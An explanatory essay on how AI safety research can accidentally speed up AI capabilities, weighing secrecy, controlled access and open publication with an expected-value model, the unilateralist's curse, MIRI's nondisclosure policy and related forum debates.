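# When safety research speeds up AI: how the chance of accidental acceleration bears on secrecy, controlled access and open publication

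## How safety research can speed up AI, and the three ways to handle a finding

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend and to prevent catastrophic failures. Some of it also makes AI systems more useful or powerful, and so may lead to dangerous systems sooner. One clear example is a method OpenAI's Alignment team found in the early 2020s, which made language models follow instructions far better than before. A team with such a finding can keep it inside the organisation, share it with chosen outsiders or publish it, as OpenAI's team did in March 2022.

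*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a safety problem. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what users asked, and it often invented facts, produced toxic text or ignored instructions. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Contractors write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of its answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

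The team named the resulting models InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training that reduced false statements also gave OpenAI a better product.

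### Basic terms

Alignment research is the main technical part of safety research. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Other writers use a stricter definition that requires agreement with the goals of humanity as a whole.

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research aims to extend them. Guest and colleagues count a system as more capable if it performs better on some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. By that definition, InstructGPT was more capable at what OpenAI's customers asked for. It was at first slightly less capable on some academic tests, such as translation from French, but the team recovered most of the loss by adjusting the training. The labels "safety" and "capabilities" therefore describe researchers' aims, and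 one piece of work can have both effects.

Accidental acceleration happens when safety research unintentionally makes more capable AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hobbhahn and Räuker give the example of a team that stumbles on a more efficient training technique while doing alignment research. They also discuss deliberate acceleration, in which organisations push the state of the art and then let only safety-minded groups use the result.

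The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which may include others making the same discovery. If a second laboratory would have found the same method four months later, the first laboratory's paper saved its readers at most four months. InstructGPT had forerunners, since researchers had used human feedback to train simulated robots and game-playing programs in 2017, and other groups were already training language models on public collections of tasks phrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of those collections for comparison, and their raters clearly preferred InstructGPT. The substitute available in 2022 was therefore weaker, at least on the prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote.

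### Four routes from a safety finding to faster AI

Capabilities researchers can use technical ideas from safety research to build stronger models. One example comes from interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to reconstruct, from a network's internal numbers, the algorithms it has learned, which might one day expose a deceptive model. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Poli and colleagues extended the length of text a model can handle. Poli and colleagues wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. Even so, Guest and colleagues suspect that such spillovers add little, because so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. The size of past effects is disputed.

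Safety methods can also speed up AI by making products more useful. A more useful product attracts paying customers, whose payments help fund the next, larger round of training. Guest and colleagues think RLHF may have worked this way for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A successful product also draws in competitors. After ChatGPT appeared, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted much more of its effort to AI products. A more useful AI system is also a better tool for the engineers building its successor.

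Safety work can also remove a reason to wait. A developer may hold back a system because it misbehaves or has weak safeguards, and fixing the problem lets the developer go ahead. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced such a wait on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on security by January, so pre-training will start sooner if the security work goes well. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the harmful case, in which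 a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Some critics conclude that researchers should choose different problems.

The last way safety research can speed up AI is by training people and drawing attention to the field. Safety and capabilities research require much the same skills and computing equipment, so people trained in one can move to the other. Arguments that AI could be very dangerous are usually also arguments that it could be very powerful, and some listeners respond by building it. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A reputation for safety also helps companies hire. Amodei, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because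 the company was known for some responsible practice. Presumably a fair number of them now work on capabilities. Safety work may now add little to public interest in AI, since AI already gets so much attention.

### What publication policy can control

Publication policy mainly affects the reuse of technical ideas, because a researcher at another company cannot copy a method she has never seen. The effects through products, deployment and people can all begin inside the developer that made the finding, even if it publishes nothing.

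InstructGPT illustrates this. Most of the prompts in its training data came from customers using an earlier InstructGPT model on a page where OpenAI let people try its systems. That earlier model had learned only from sample answers. Customers were therefore using an early version of the product before outsiders could read the paper. If the team had kept the full method secret, OpenAI could still have sold the better model and spent the income on the next one, and the team would still have known what it had learned.

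These effects can start without publication, but publication can enlarge them. A rival that reads the paper can improve its own product or clear the same obstacle to deployment, and a striking result attracts students and funders.

How much secrecy achieves therefore depends on who practises it. A small institute with no products and no capabilities staff can prevent most of its contribution to acceleration by keeping its findings secret. A company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, employs capabilities researchers who may hear of a finding informally and use it in their own work, unless the company also restricts access to it internally.

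### The scale from secrecy to open publication

Secrecy means keeping a finding inside the organisation that made it unless there is a specific reason to release it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, adopted this policy and described its research as nondisclosed by default. Hobbhahn and Räuker report that MIRI adopted it because its results might speed up AI.

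Under controlled access, an organisation shares a finding only with chosen people or organisations, under conditions. Guest and colleagues suggest that holders of "dual-use" findings, which help with both safety and capabilities, consider sharing them only with people who work directly on safeguards. They name the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had both expressed some intention to help with such sharing. They also warn that controlled access conflicts with scientific norms of openness and makes a finding harder for others to check and build on, so it will often be the wrong choice.

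Open publication makes a finding available to anyone, capabilities researchers included.

Secrecy, controlled access and open publication are points on a scale, with many options between them. An organisation can share a result with only the staff who need it, or with the whole company. It can announce that a problem has a solution but withhold the solution, publish an idea without the code and data, or brief a government institute now and the public in a year. It can publish a secret result later, but it can hardly recall a paper that other laboratories have read.

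Releasing a finding is also separate from releasing a model. A developer can publicly explain how it trained a system while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, on its own computers. Guest and colleagues use the term "structured access" for arrangements that let outsiders use a model, through a web page for example, without receiving the weights.

A developer must first decide whether to do the research at all. Declining a project closes all four routes but gives up whatever protection the work would have provided. Doing the research and keeping it secret preserves that protection for the organisation itself but leaves the internal routes open. A developer that worries mainly about what its own product team will do with a finding therefore has more to gain from its choice of projects than from stricter publication rules. The release decision matters more for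 a developer that worries about other laboratories.

### Information hazards and differential technological development

The debate over how to handle safety findings draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or in a general idea without any details. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to help others repeat it. Drawing attention to a known fact can also be hazardous, because people then know where to look.

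Holding back a safety paper's code does not remove the hazard if the abstract gives away the idea. EleutherAI, which set out to release an open model similar to GPT-3, claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment OpenAI published the paper. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows how much some people think it matters to prove that something can be done. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because secrecy suggests that there is something worth finding. His paper catalogues the harms that information can cause, but does not estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

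One of his military examples resembles accidental acceleration. A country with a secure lead in weapons may be worse off if it invents new ones quickly, because its discoveries leak and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. This can be harmful even if no rival pulls ahead.

The other idea, differential technological development, is older. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argues that technologies with large commercial potential are difficult to ban, but that societies have more influence over how fast different technologies develop and in what order. He concludes that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, such as vaccines against engineered disease.

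In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence in any case. The principle supports delaying AI only if extra time would make AI itself safer and this outweighs the risks of waiting. Guest and colleagues apply the same thinking within AI when they ask for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on dangerous capabilities. By that standard, a finding that speeds up both can still be worth releasing if it advances the safeguards enough.

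### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now do a growing part of the work that produces their successors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei sees this feedback loop emerging across the industry, including at Anthropic. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this automation.

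Several developers have since called for a slower pace themselves. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic added an experimental rule to its training delay. It will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, said the pause set it back competitively, Business Standard reported. Companies are now giving up competitive ground to gain time, and a safety finding that speeds up their rivals would leave them with less of it.

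On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Under such a rule, an advance in interpretability could permit the next, more capable model.

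## How the probability of acceleration enters the decision

A laboratory that publishes an advance in interpretability may help safety researchers elsewhere, but it may also help its rivals build a stronger model sooner. Whether it should publish depends on the chance of speeding up rivals, how much it would speed them up, the harm that would do, and the benefit the laboratory gives up by staying silent. A small expected-value model, which averages over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, shows how these quantities combine. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

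### Open publication compared with secrecy

The model starts with four quantities:

- p is the chance that open publication makes more capable AI arrive earlier than it would under secrecy.
- d is the number of months gained if that happens.
- c is the harm from each month of earlier arrival.
- B is the safety benefit of open publication over secrecy, in the same units as the harm.

All four describe the difference between publishing and not publishing. If a company's product team will use a finding either way, the resulting acceleration does not count towards p or d. B covers the gains from other people learning of the finding, for example when they check it, build on it or apply it to their own models. It does not include what the company gains by using the finding to make its own systems safer.

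The expected harm of publication is p·d·c, so open publication beats secrecy when B > p·d·c. The two are equally good at the break-even probability, p* = B/(d·c).

Suppose that c = 1, d = 1 and B = 0.2. One unit is then the harm from one month of acceleration, and the safety benefit is worth a fifth of that, or about six days of extra time. The break-even probability is 20%. If the only choices are to publish or withhold, a laboratory should publish if it puts the chance of acceleration at 5% and withhold if it puts the chance at 50%.

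### Adding controlled access

Controlled access keeps part of the benefit and part of the risk. Let s be the share of the benefit B that survives, and l the share of the expected harm that remains. The harm that remains comes from leaks and from recipients who use the finding to build stronger systems themselves. With secrecy as the zero point, the three options are worth:

- open publication: B − p·d·c
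- controlled access: s·B − l·p·d·c
- secrecy: 0

Moving from controlled access to open publication adds (1−s)·B in benefit and (1−l)·p·d·c in expected harm. The move is worthwhile when the added benefit exceeds the added harm, which means p is below p*·(1−s)/(1−l). Controlled access is better than secrecy when s·B exceeds l·p·d·c, or equivalently when p is below p*·s/l. Controlled access is therefore the best option when p is above the first limit and below the second.

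Controlled access is the best option for some range of probabilities only if (1−s)/(1−l) is smaller than s/l, which simplifies to s > l. It therefore has to preserve a larger share of the benefit (s) than of the risk (l). If it kept half of each, it would be worth half as much as open publication, so whenever it was better than secrecy, open publication would be better still.

With s = 0.6 and l = 0.3, the lower limit is 20% × 0.4/0.7, or about 11%, and the upper limit is 20% × 0.6/0.3, or 40%. Open publication is best below 11%, controlled access between 11% and 40%, and secrecy above 40%.

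| Chance of acceleration (p) | Open publication | Controlled access | Secrecy | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0 | Open publication |
| 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | Controlled access |
| 60% | −0.40 | −0.06 | 0 | Secrecy |

At a 20% probability of acceleration, publication and secrecy are equally good, but controlled access is better than both. Controlled access is best at the break-even probability whenever s is greater than l, because that probability then falls inside the band.

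Doubling d to two months halves every threshold. The break-even probability falls to 10%, and the limits of the band fall to about 6% and 20%. Doubling c or halving B has the same effect.

Better control over leaks mainly changes the choice between controlled access and secrecy. If l falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the lower limit only drops from 11% to 9%, but the upper limit rises to 120%. No probability can be that high, so secrecy is never best. Even if acceleration were certain, controlled access would bring 0.12 in benefit and 0.1 in harm. This result also depends on the size of the possible acceleration. If d = 2 and l = 0.1, the upper limit falls to 60%. Estimating how low a real organisation can keep l requires evidence from outside the model.

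### Why the probability alone settles nothing

A 1% chance of speeding up AI by 12 months does as much expected harm as a 12% chance of speeding it up by one month, because the expected acceleration in both cases is 0.12 months, or between three and four days. An argument is therefore incomplete if it supports publishing only because the chance of helping capabilities is 1%, or secrecy only because the research will probably help capabilities a little.

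It can be easier to think in expected days of acceleration. In the worked example, open publication is best below about three and a half days, secrecy is best above about 12 days, and controlled access is best in between. Both of the cases above fall just inside the range for controlled access.

Two people who agree on p and d can still disagree about publication because they disagree about c. Someone who thinks earlier arrival does little harm will set c near zero, which raises the break-even probability above 100%. The model also treats each month of earlier arrival as equally harmful. If losing a year would be more than 12 times as bad as losing a month, perhaps because an important safety project could no longer finish in time, the 1% chance of a 12-month speedup is the worse of the two. Researchers disagree about the size of c and about how large p and d have been in the past.

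### When others would find it anyway

A common argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon make the same discovery. If so, the first paper gives its readers only a head start, so rediscovery reduces d. It also reduces B, because safety researchers would soon have had the finding anyway.

If rediscovery halves both the possible acceleration, d, and the safety benefit, B, the break-even probability, p*, stays the same. In the worked example, d falls to 0.5 and B to 0.1, so p* is still 20%. The decision matters half as much, but the right choice is the same. The prospect of rediscovery favours publication only when it reduces the possible acceleration more than it reduces the safety benefit.

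The harm from acceleration (d) could fall while the safety benefit of publishing (B) stays the same. This could happen if rival companies were about to discover a method themselves and keep it private. Publication would then give them little, but outside safety researchers would gain something they could not get otherwise. If d halves and B does not change, the break-even probability doubles to 40%. The case for publishing is weaker when most safety researchers have already heard about a finding in private and capabilities researchers have not, because B is then small and d is unchanged.

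Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, make a similar comparison for the misuse of AI, asking whether a published result will help attackers more than defenders. They say the answer depends partly on independent discovery outside the scientific community and on whether an adequate defence is possible. Publishing a software vulnerability often favours defenders, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research. Their warning also applies to acceleration, though it is a different harm from misuse, because B is large only if the people who want to make AI safer can act on what they read.

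The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects the argument from rediscovery more firmly. It calls "dangerous" the claim that pushing capabilities matters little if others will do similar work shortly afterwards. Its example is a defence of RLHF by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the method at OpenAI. Christiano wrote that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it. In the model, the argument from rediscovery is partly right. Rediscovery reduces d to the length of the head start but not to zero, and a head start of a few weeks can still outweigh a small benefit. How often others rediscover findings is an empirical question.

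### Waiting when a release is irreversible

So far the model treats the decision as a single choice made today. Publication cannot be undone, but a laboratory that holds back can still publish later. That option makes holding back more valuable if the laboratory expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

If a finding has a 10% chance of speeding up AI by one month and B is still 0.2, publishing it today is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, slightly more than controlled access at 0.09. If the laboratory will know for certain in six months whether the finding speeds up AI, it can wait and decide then. There is a 90% chance that the finding proves harmless, in which case the laboratory publishes it and gains 0.2. Otherwise the laboratory keeps it secret and gains nothing. If the delay itself causes no loss, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, nearly twice as much as publishing today.

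Delay usually reduces the benefit of publication, because other safety researchers work without the finding for six months and a result about one generation of models may be less useful once developers have moved to the next. In this example, waiting is still the better plan if the delay removes less than about 44% of the benefit.

For a finding with only a 1% chance of acceleration, publishing today is worth 0.19 and waiting is worth at most 0.198. Waiting is then better only if it reduces the benefit by less than about 4%. The option to wait is most valuable when a bad outcome is reasonably likely and would be much worse than losing the benefit.

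These figures apply only if the laboratory will learn the truth. If it learns nothing that could change its decision, waiting only delays the benefit. An organisation that temporarily holds back a result therefore needs a way to learn more, such as asking trusted engineers whether they could use it, or watching whether others publish something similar. Controlled access can help, because the first recipients get some of the benefit while they examine the risk. But sharing the result with each additional recipient is also a small step that the laboratory cannot reverse.

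### Small risks across many papers

A risk that looks negligible for one paper may not be negligible for a whole field. If 100 papers each have an independent 1% chance of speeding up AI by a month, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, and the expected total speedup is one month.

The benefits also add up. At 0.2 units per paper, the 100 papers bring 20 units of benefit against one unit of expected harm. If each paper passes the test on its own and their effects add, the whole collection passes too. Adding up small risks shows that a field should not treat them as zero, but it is not in itself an argument for secrecy.

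A set of papers can have a worse overall effect than separate assessments of each paper suggest. Two papers that are harmless separately may together give a capabilities researcher what she needs. The hundredth paper on a topic may add little safety benefit while still carrying some risk. And if everyone uses the same mistaken reasoning to estimate the probability of acceleration, the errors will not cancel out. A field that believes each of its papers has a 1% chance of accelerating AI, when the true figure is 10%, will underestimate the expected number of such papers tenfold.

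An average can also hide a few dangerous papers. Suppose that 98 of the 100 papers carry no risk and the other two each have a 50% chance of speeding up AI by a month. The average is still 1%. Publishing everything is worth 19 units. Withholding those two papers gives up 0.4 units of benefit but avoids one unit of expected harm, which raises the total to 19.6. A single policy for the whole field would miss this gain, which is only possible if someone can identify the two papers before they are published.

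### When many people hold the same finding

The decision changes again when several groups hold the same finding and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that publication will then happen too often, even if every group wants only the common good. Each group estimates the value of publishing, and some estimates are too high. The group with the most optimistic estimate publishes, even if all the others would hold back.

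In their model, N people, none of them biased or selfish, each see the true value of an action plus a random error, and each acts if the result looks positive. Suppose the action is harmful and each person has a chance q of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is then 1 − (1 − q)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person misjudges the action about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

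Four laboratories with the same safety finding might each estimate p, d, c and B in good faith. Even if three conclude that publication would do more harm than good, the finding becomes available to everyone once the fourth publishes it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by setting a stricter threshold. A laboratory's decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have held back, and their restraint is some evidence that publication is a bad idea. In the paper's example, true values vary around zero by as much as the errors in the estimates do. A single holder would act on any estimate above zero, but two holders should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1.

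The group can also pool its information or take a vote. In a simulated case with five people, a majority vote came close to the best possible result. But a laboratory with a hazardous finding may not know who else has it, and asking may reveal the finding. The three philosophers suggest that the laboratory then imagine the vote, and publish only if it thinks most of those who could publish would be in favour.

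The same problem occurs in reverse when any one of several people can block an action, because the most pessimistic of them then decides. A company that lets each of five reviewers veto a paper will therefore keep too many harmless findings secret.

Critics of the principle have some historical support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have made the past better, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession in its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They add that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse, but that this pressure is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality and being first.

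Whether the principle helps therefore depends on the pressures researchers already face. Academic AI researchers build their careers on publications, so they face little pressure that would offset the curse. Staff at an organisation that keeps findings secret by default already face strong pressure against publishing, and a stricter threshold could make their decisions worse.

### The ratio model and its unknown inputs

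Another simple model, proposed by Christiano, estimates the ratio of safety research's harm to its benefit by multiplying three guesses. The first is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), which he puts at 1% or 10% depending on the definition. The second is how much these people speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, compared with working on capabilities directly, which he guesses is 10%. The third is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, for which he suggests 10. The product is between 1% and 10%, so on these guesses the harm is at most a tenth of the benefit.

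The expected-value model contains a similar ratio, p/p*, which is the expected harm p·d·c divided by B. Publication is better than secrecy when this ratio is below one. But Christiano's figure describes safety research as a whole, including effects that would occur even without publication. It is also an average over the field, so it is a poor guide to an unusual paper.

The forum post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts his model to single publications. (Prosaic alignment research deals with AI systems built by roughly current methods, and an s-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale.) Its author proposes three comparisons:

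- how many researchers will apply the publication to alignment, compared with capabilities;
- how much capabilities progress will come from it if people use it for alignment, compared with using it for capabilities;
- how good the resulting progress in alignment would be, compared with how bad the progress in capabilities would be.

Multiplying these ratios would not give a verdict, because a high value favours publication in the first and third comparisons but counts against it in the second. They work better as a checklist, and the first is a reminder that the audience affects both benefit and harm. The ratios also leave out controlled access, although the post recommends thinking carefully about whom to show a risky idea. The author also warns that a partly successful alignment method might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering, a danger that neither model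 includes.

The author's main objection to the ratio model is that nobody knows its inputs. "Hard numbers are essentially impossible to conjure", the author writes, and people rarely have honest intuitions about their own important ideas, let alone correct ones. The author concludes that if a favourable verdict depends on one of these nearly unknowable inputs, sharing the work openly may not be safe.

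The same objection applies to p, d, c and B, but rough ranges are sometimes enough. Suppose a laboratory in the worked example thinks p is between 1% and 5% and d is at most one month. The expected acceleration is then no more than 0.05 months, well below the limit of 0.114 for open publication, so the laboratory does not need a better estimate. If it thinks p could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, any of the three options could be the right one, and the laboratory needs a better estimate of p before it can use the model to choose.

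Treating every uncertainty as a reason to hold back also has drawbacks. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to the post that newcomers tend to overestimate the harm their work could do and become too anxious to publish. He doubted that first research projects are important enough to justify this anxiety. The post's author had suggested that a quick assessment could tell newcomers when to consult someone more experienced, but Nanda answered that even this puts people off, and that he would write fewer posts himself if he had to get each one checked. The author later agreed in an added note, writing that they had been too new to the field to judge which findings were dangerous, and that their determination never to advance capabilities had slowed their own progress.

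Nanda also objected to treating irreversibility as a sufficient argument for withholding something. He pointed out that almost every comment on the internet is irreversible, so a person who wants to withhold something must also show that the expected consequences are large. The waiting example supports his point for the finding with a 1% chance of acceleration, where even a small loss from delay makes it better to publish at once. At 10%, waiting can be quite valuable, provided the laboratory will learn enough to change its decision.

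## The case for secrecy by default

MIRI announced its policy of secrecy by default in November 2018, saying it would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness.

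Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The policy covered an unusual kind of research that MIRI calls "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 reasoned badly about infinity, but a student today can learn concepts that clear up the confusion. MIRI wanted the same clarity about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. It was also looking for new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start. These would replace gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train today's neural networks.

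### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's main safety argument is that nobody can tell in advance whether an insight of this kind will help capabilities research. He illustrates the two possibilities with examples from mathematics.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so calculations pick up small rounding errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This tells the user how large the error can be, but it doesn't reduce the computer's work. Discovering interval arithmetic therefore makes calculation safer with no risk of speeding up AI. Soares writes that if MIRI's insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers adopt them.

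The second example is probability theory. Although it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, probability theory and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning. Researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. A successful theory of how to aim AI systems might likewise open new directions in capabilities research, so it is much less clear that MIRI should publish such a theory.

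An insight's consequences may appear only five or ten years later, through ideas that other people build on it. Soares therefore treats research close to alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless" and accepts that some delays may be very long. This is stricter than the six-month wait considered earlier. Soares acknowledges that later release gives others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will duplicate the work in the meantime.

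If nobody can predict which capabilities an insight will unlock, nobody can predict all its uses for safety either, and outsiders might have found some of those uses if the insight had been published. Uncertainty favours secrecy only if the unexpected harms are likely to outweigh the unexpected benefits. MIRI had reason to think they would, because it expected unaligned AI to be catastrophic and saw few outsiders working on the problems it considered central.

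Soares concedes that acceleration is less of a worry if deep learning is already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. A new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of its effect would come from direct use on existing systems. Soares kept the policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

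This concession soon became more important by MIRI's own estimates. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. But the concession applies only to theories that take years to reach engineers, not to a training method that developers can use at once, such as RLHF.

### Thinking more freely

Soares gives another reason for secrecy, which would hold even if MIRI's results were harmless. He argues that researchers who worry that their ideas might advance AI capabilities flinch from having those ideas. Checking each thought for distant consequences is tiring, so they avoid whole areas, perhaps including those that contain the answers. With secrecy as the default, they can have an idea, discuss it with colleagues and judge its safety only if someone wants to release it.

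This argument specifically supports a default rule. If a laboratory decides whether to publish after each discovery, its researchers know that any conversation might lead to a publication, so they start worrying again. MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone understood that ideas would stay private unless all agreed, after a lengthy process, to release them. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely.

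The evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not compare the closed sessions with anything else. Retreats may also help for reasons other than secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) suggests that much of the energy of small research retreats comes from their novelty and fixed length.

Soares also expected secrecy to let researchers spend more time developing half-formed ideas, because they would not have to explain or defend them. He compared MIRI's early work to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of observations and diagrams on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed Faraday's discoveries into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. MIRI would likewise share its ideas once it had distilled them.

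Soares thought outsiders were getting little from MIRI's papers anyway. Logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results, describes how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Machine-learning researchers were not using it, and readers often misunderstood why MIRI cared about it. In the expected-value model, this means the safety benefit of publication, B, was small, so even a modest expected harm could justify secrecy.

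This is hard to reconcile with the fear of acceleration. If few people can use a theory to make AI safer, and few can use it to make AI stronger, then publishing it does less good and less harm, which doesn't change the choice between publication and secrecy. Soares's position is consistent only if the two groups differ, for instance because capabilities researchers could develop an idea over many years without sharing MIRI's interest in alignment. That is possible, but logical induction is not an example, because Soares presents it as a theory without practical relevance to engineers.

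### Stricter demands

Some people who worry about AI risk want individual researchers to follow a similar rule. They argue that researchers should stop publishing ideas and results about AI, and share them only with trusted colleagues, if at all. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment, so an idea that anyone can use will mostly help those building stronger systems. Alignment may also need more steps that must be done in order, which makes lost time harder to recover. On this view, researchers should ask whether a publication helps alignment more than capabilities, and even a small net benefit to capabilities is a reason not to publish.

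Critics think this view exaggerates how easily ideas speed up AI. Capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test, and they tend to ignore a new one unless experiments or a respected colleague support it. Safety research is also the smaller field, so an extra idea may matter more to it, which may favour publication.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a narrower demand. It argues that anyone who advances capabilities publicly because they think this will help alignment needs overwhelming evidence in favour of doing so, just as people would demand far more than a plausible argument from someone who proposed to steal for a good cause.

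Conjecture gives two reasons for distrusting plausible arguments here. Investors, journals and colleagues reward capabilities work, so arguments for it are easier to find and more tempting to believe. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because any group can go ahead alone. In the expected-value model, the benefit would have to exceed the estimated harm by a wide margin to meet the higher bar, because the estimates are probably too optimistic.

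The post's best example in favor of silence is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then trained their models to reason this way, which made the models considerably more capable. Conjecture concludes that the delay before the technique became public "drastically" slowed progress. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind asked for the evidence. Laboratories adopted the technique once it was public, but that does not show how much sooner they would have built stronger systems if they had heard of it earlier.

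Conjecture also argues that early advances compound, so that a small push now brings dangerous AI much closer. The same commenter replied that the push in Conjecture's graph is not small, since it cuts the remaining time by a third to a half, and also disputed the mathematics. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% overnight, the gap in capability keeps growing, but every later threshold arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether it was two years away or twenty.

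Conjecture's side replied with a hypothetical discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that sum grows by 20% a year, it reaches about $12 billion after ten years. New money can speed up AI by more than the original head start. But this argument applies to results that attract investors, such as a striking product, and gives little reason to keep a theorem secret if investors won't read it.

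The commenter also felt little of the incentive to work on capabilities that Conjecture describes, either at DeepMind or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The commenter expected social pressure and discomfort about contributing to a catastrophe to push many alignment researchers away from such work. As with the principle of conformity, a higher bar would not help researchers who are already too cautious.

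*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* claims that this excess of caution is common. The post objects to what it calls individual withdrawal, in which people who worry about AI avoid certain topics, keep their alignment results private or leave the field. It accepts that governments or groups of companies might usefully slow AI down.

The post argues that anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence must learn something about how to build a general intelligence. Researchers who avoid every idea with implications for capabilities will therefore avoid the ideas most likely to succeed. If they also hide their results from the companies building advanced systems, those companies cannot use them. According to the post, these precautions would slow AI development only slightly, because people who do not share the worry would carry on.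 The post does not estimate how long the slowdown would be and leaves readers to judge whether it justifies these drawbacks, so its conclusion rests on the assumption that withdrawal gains very little time.

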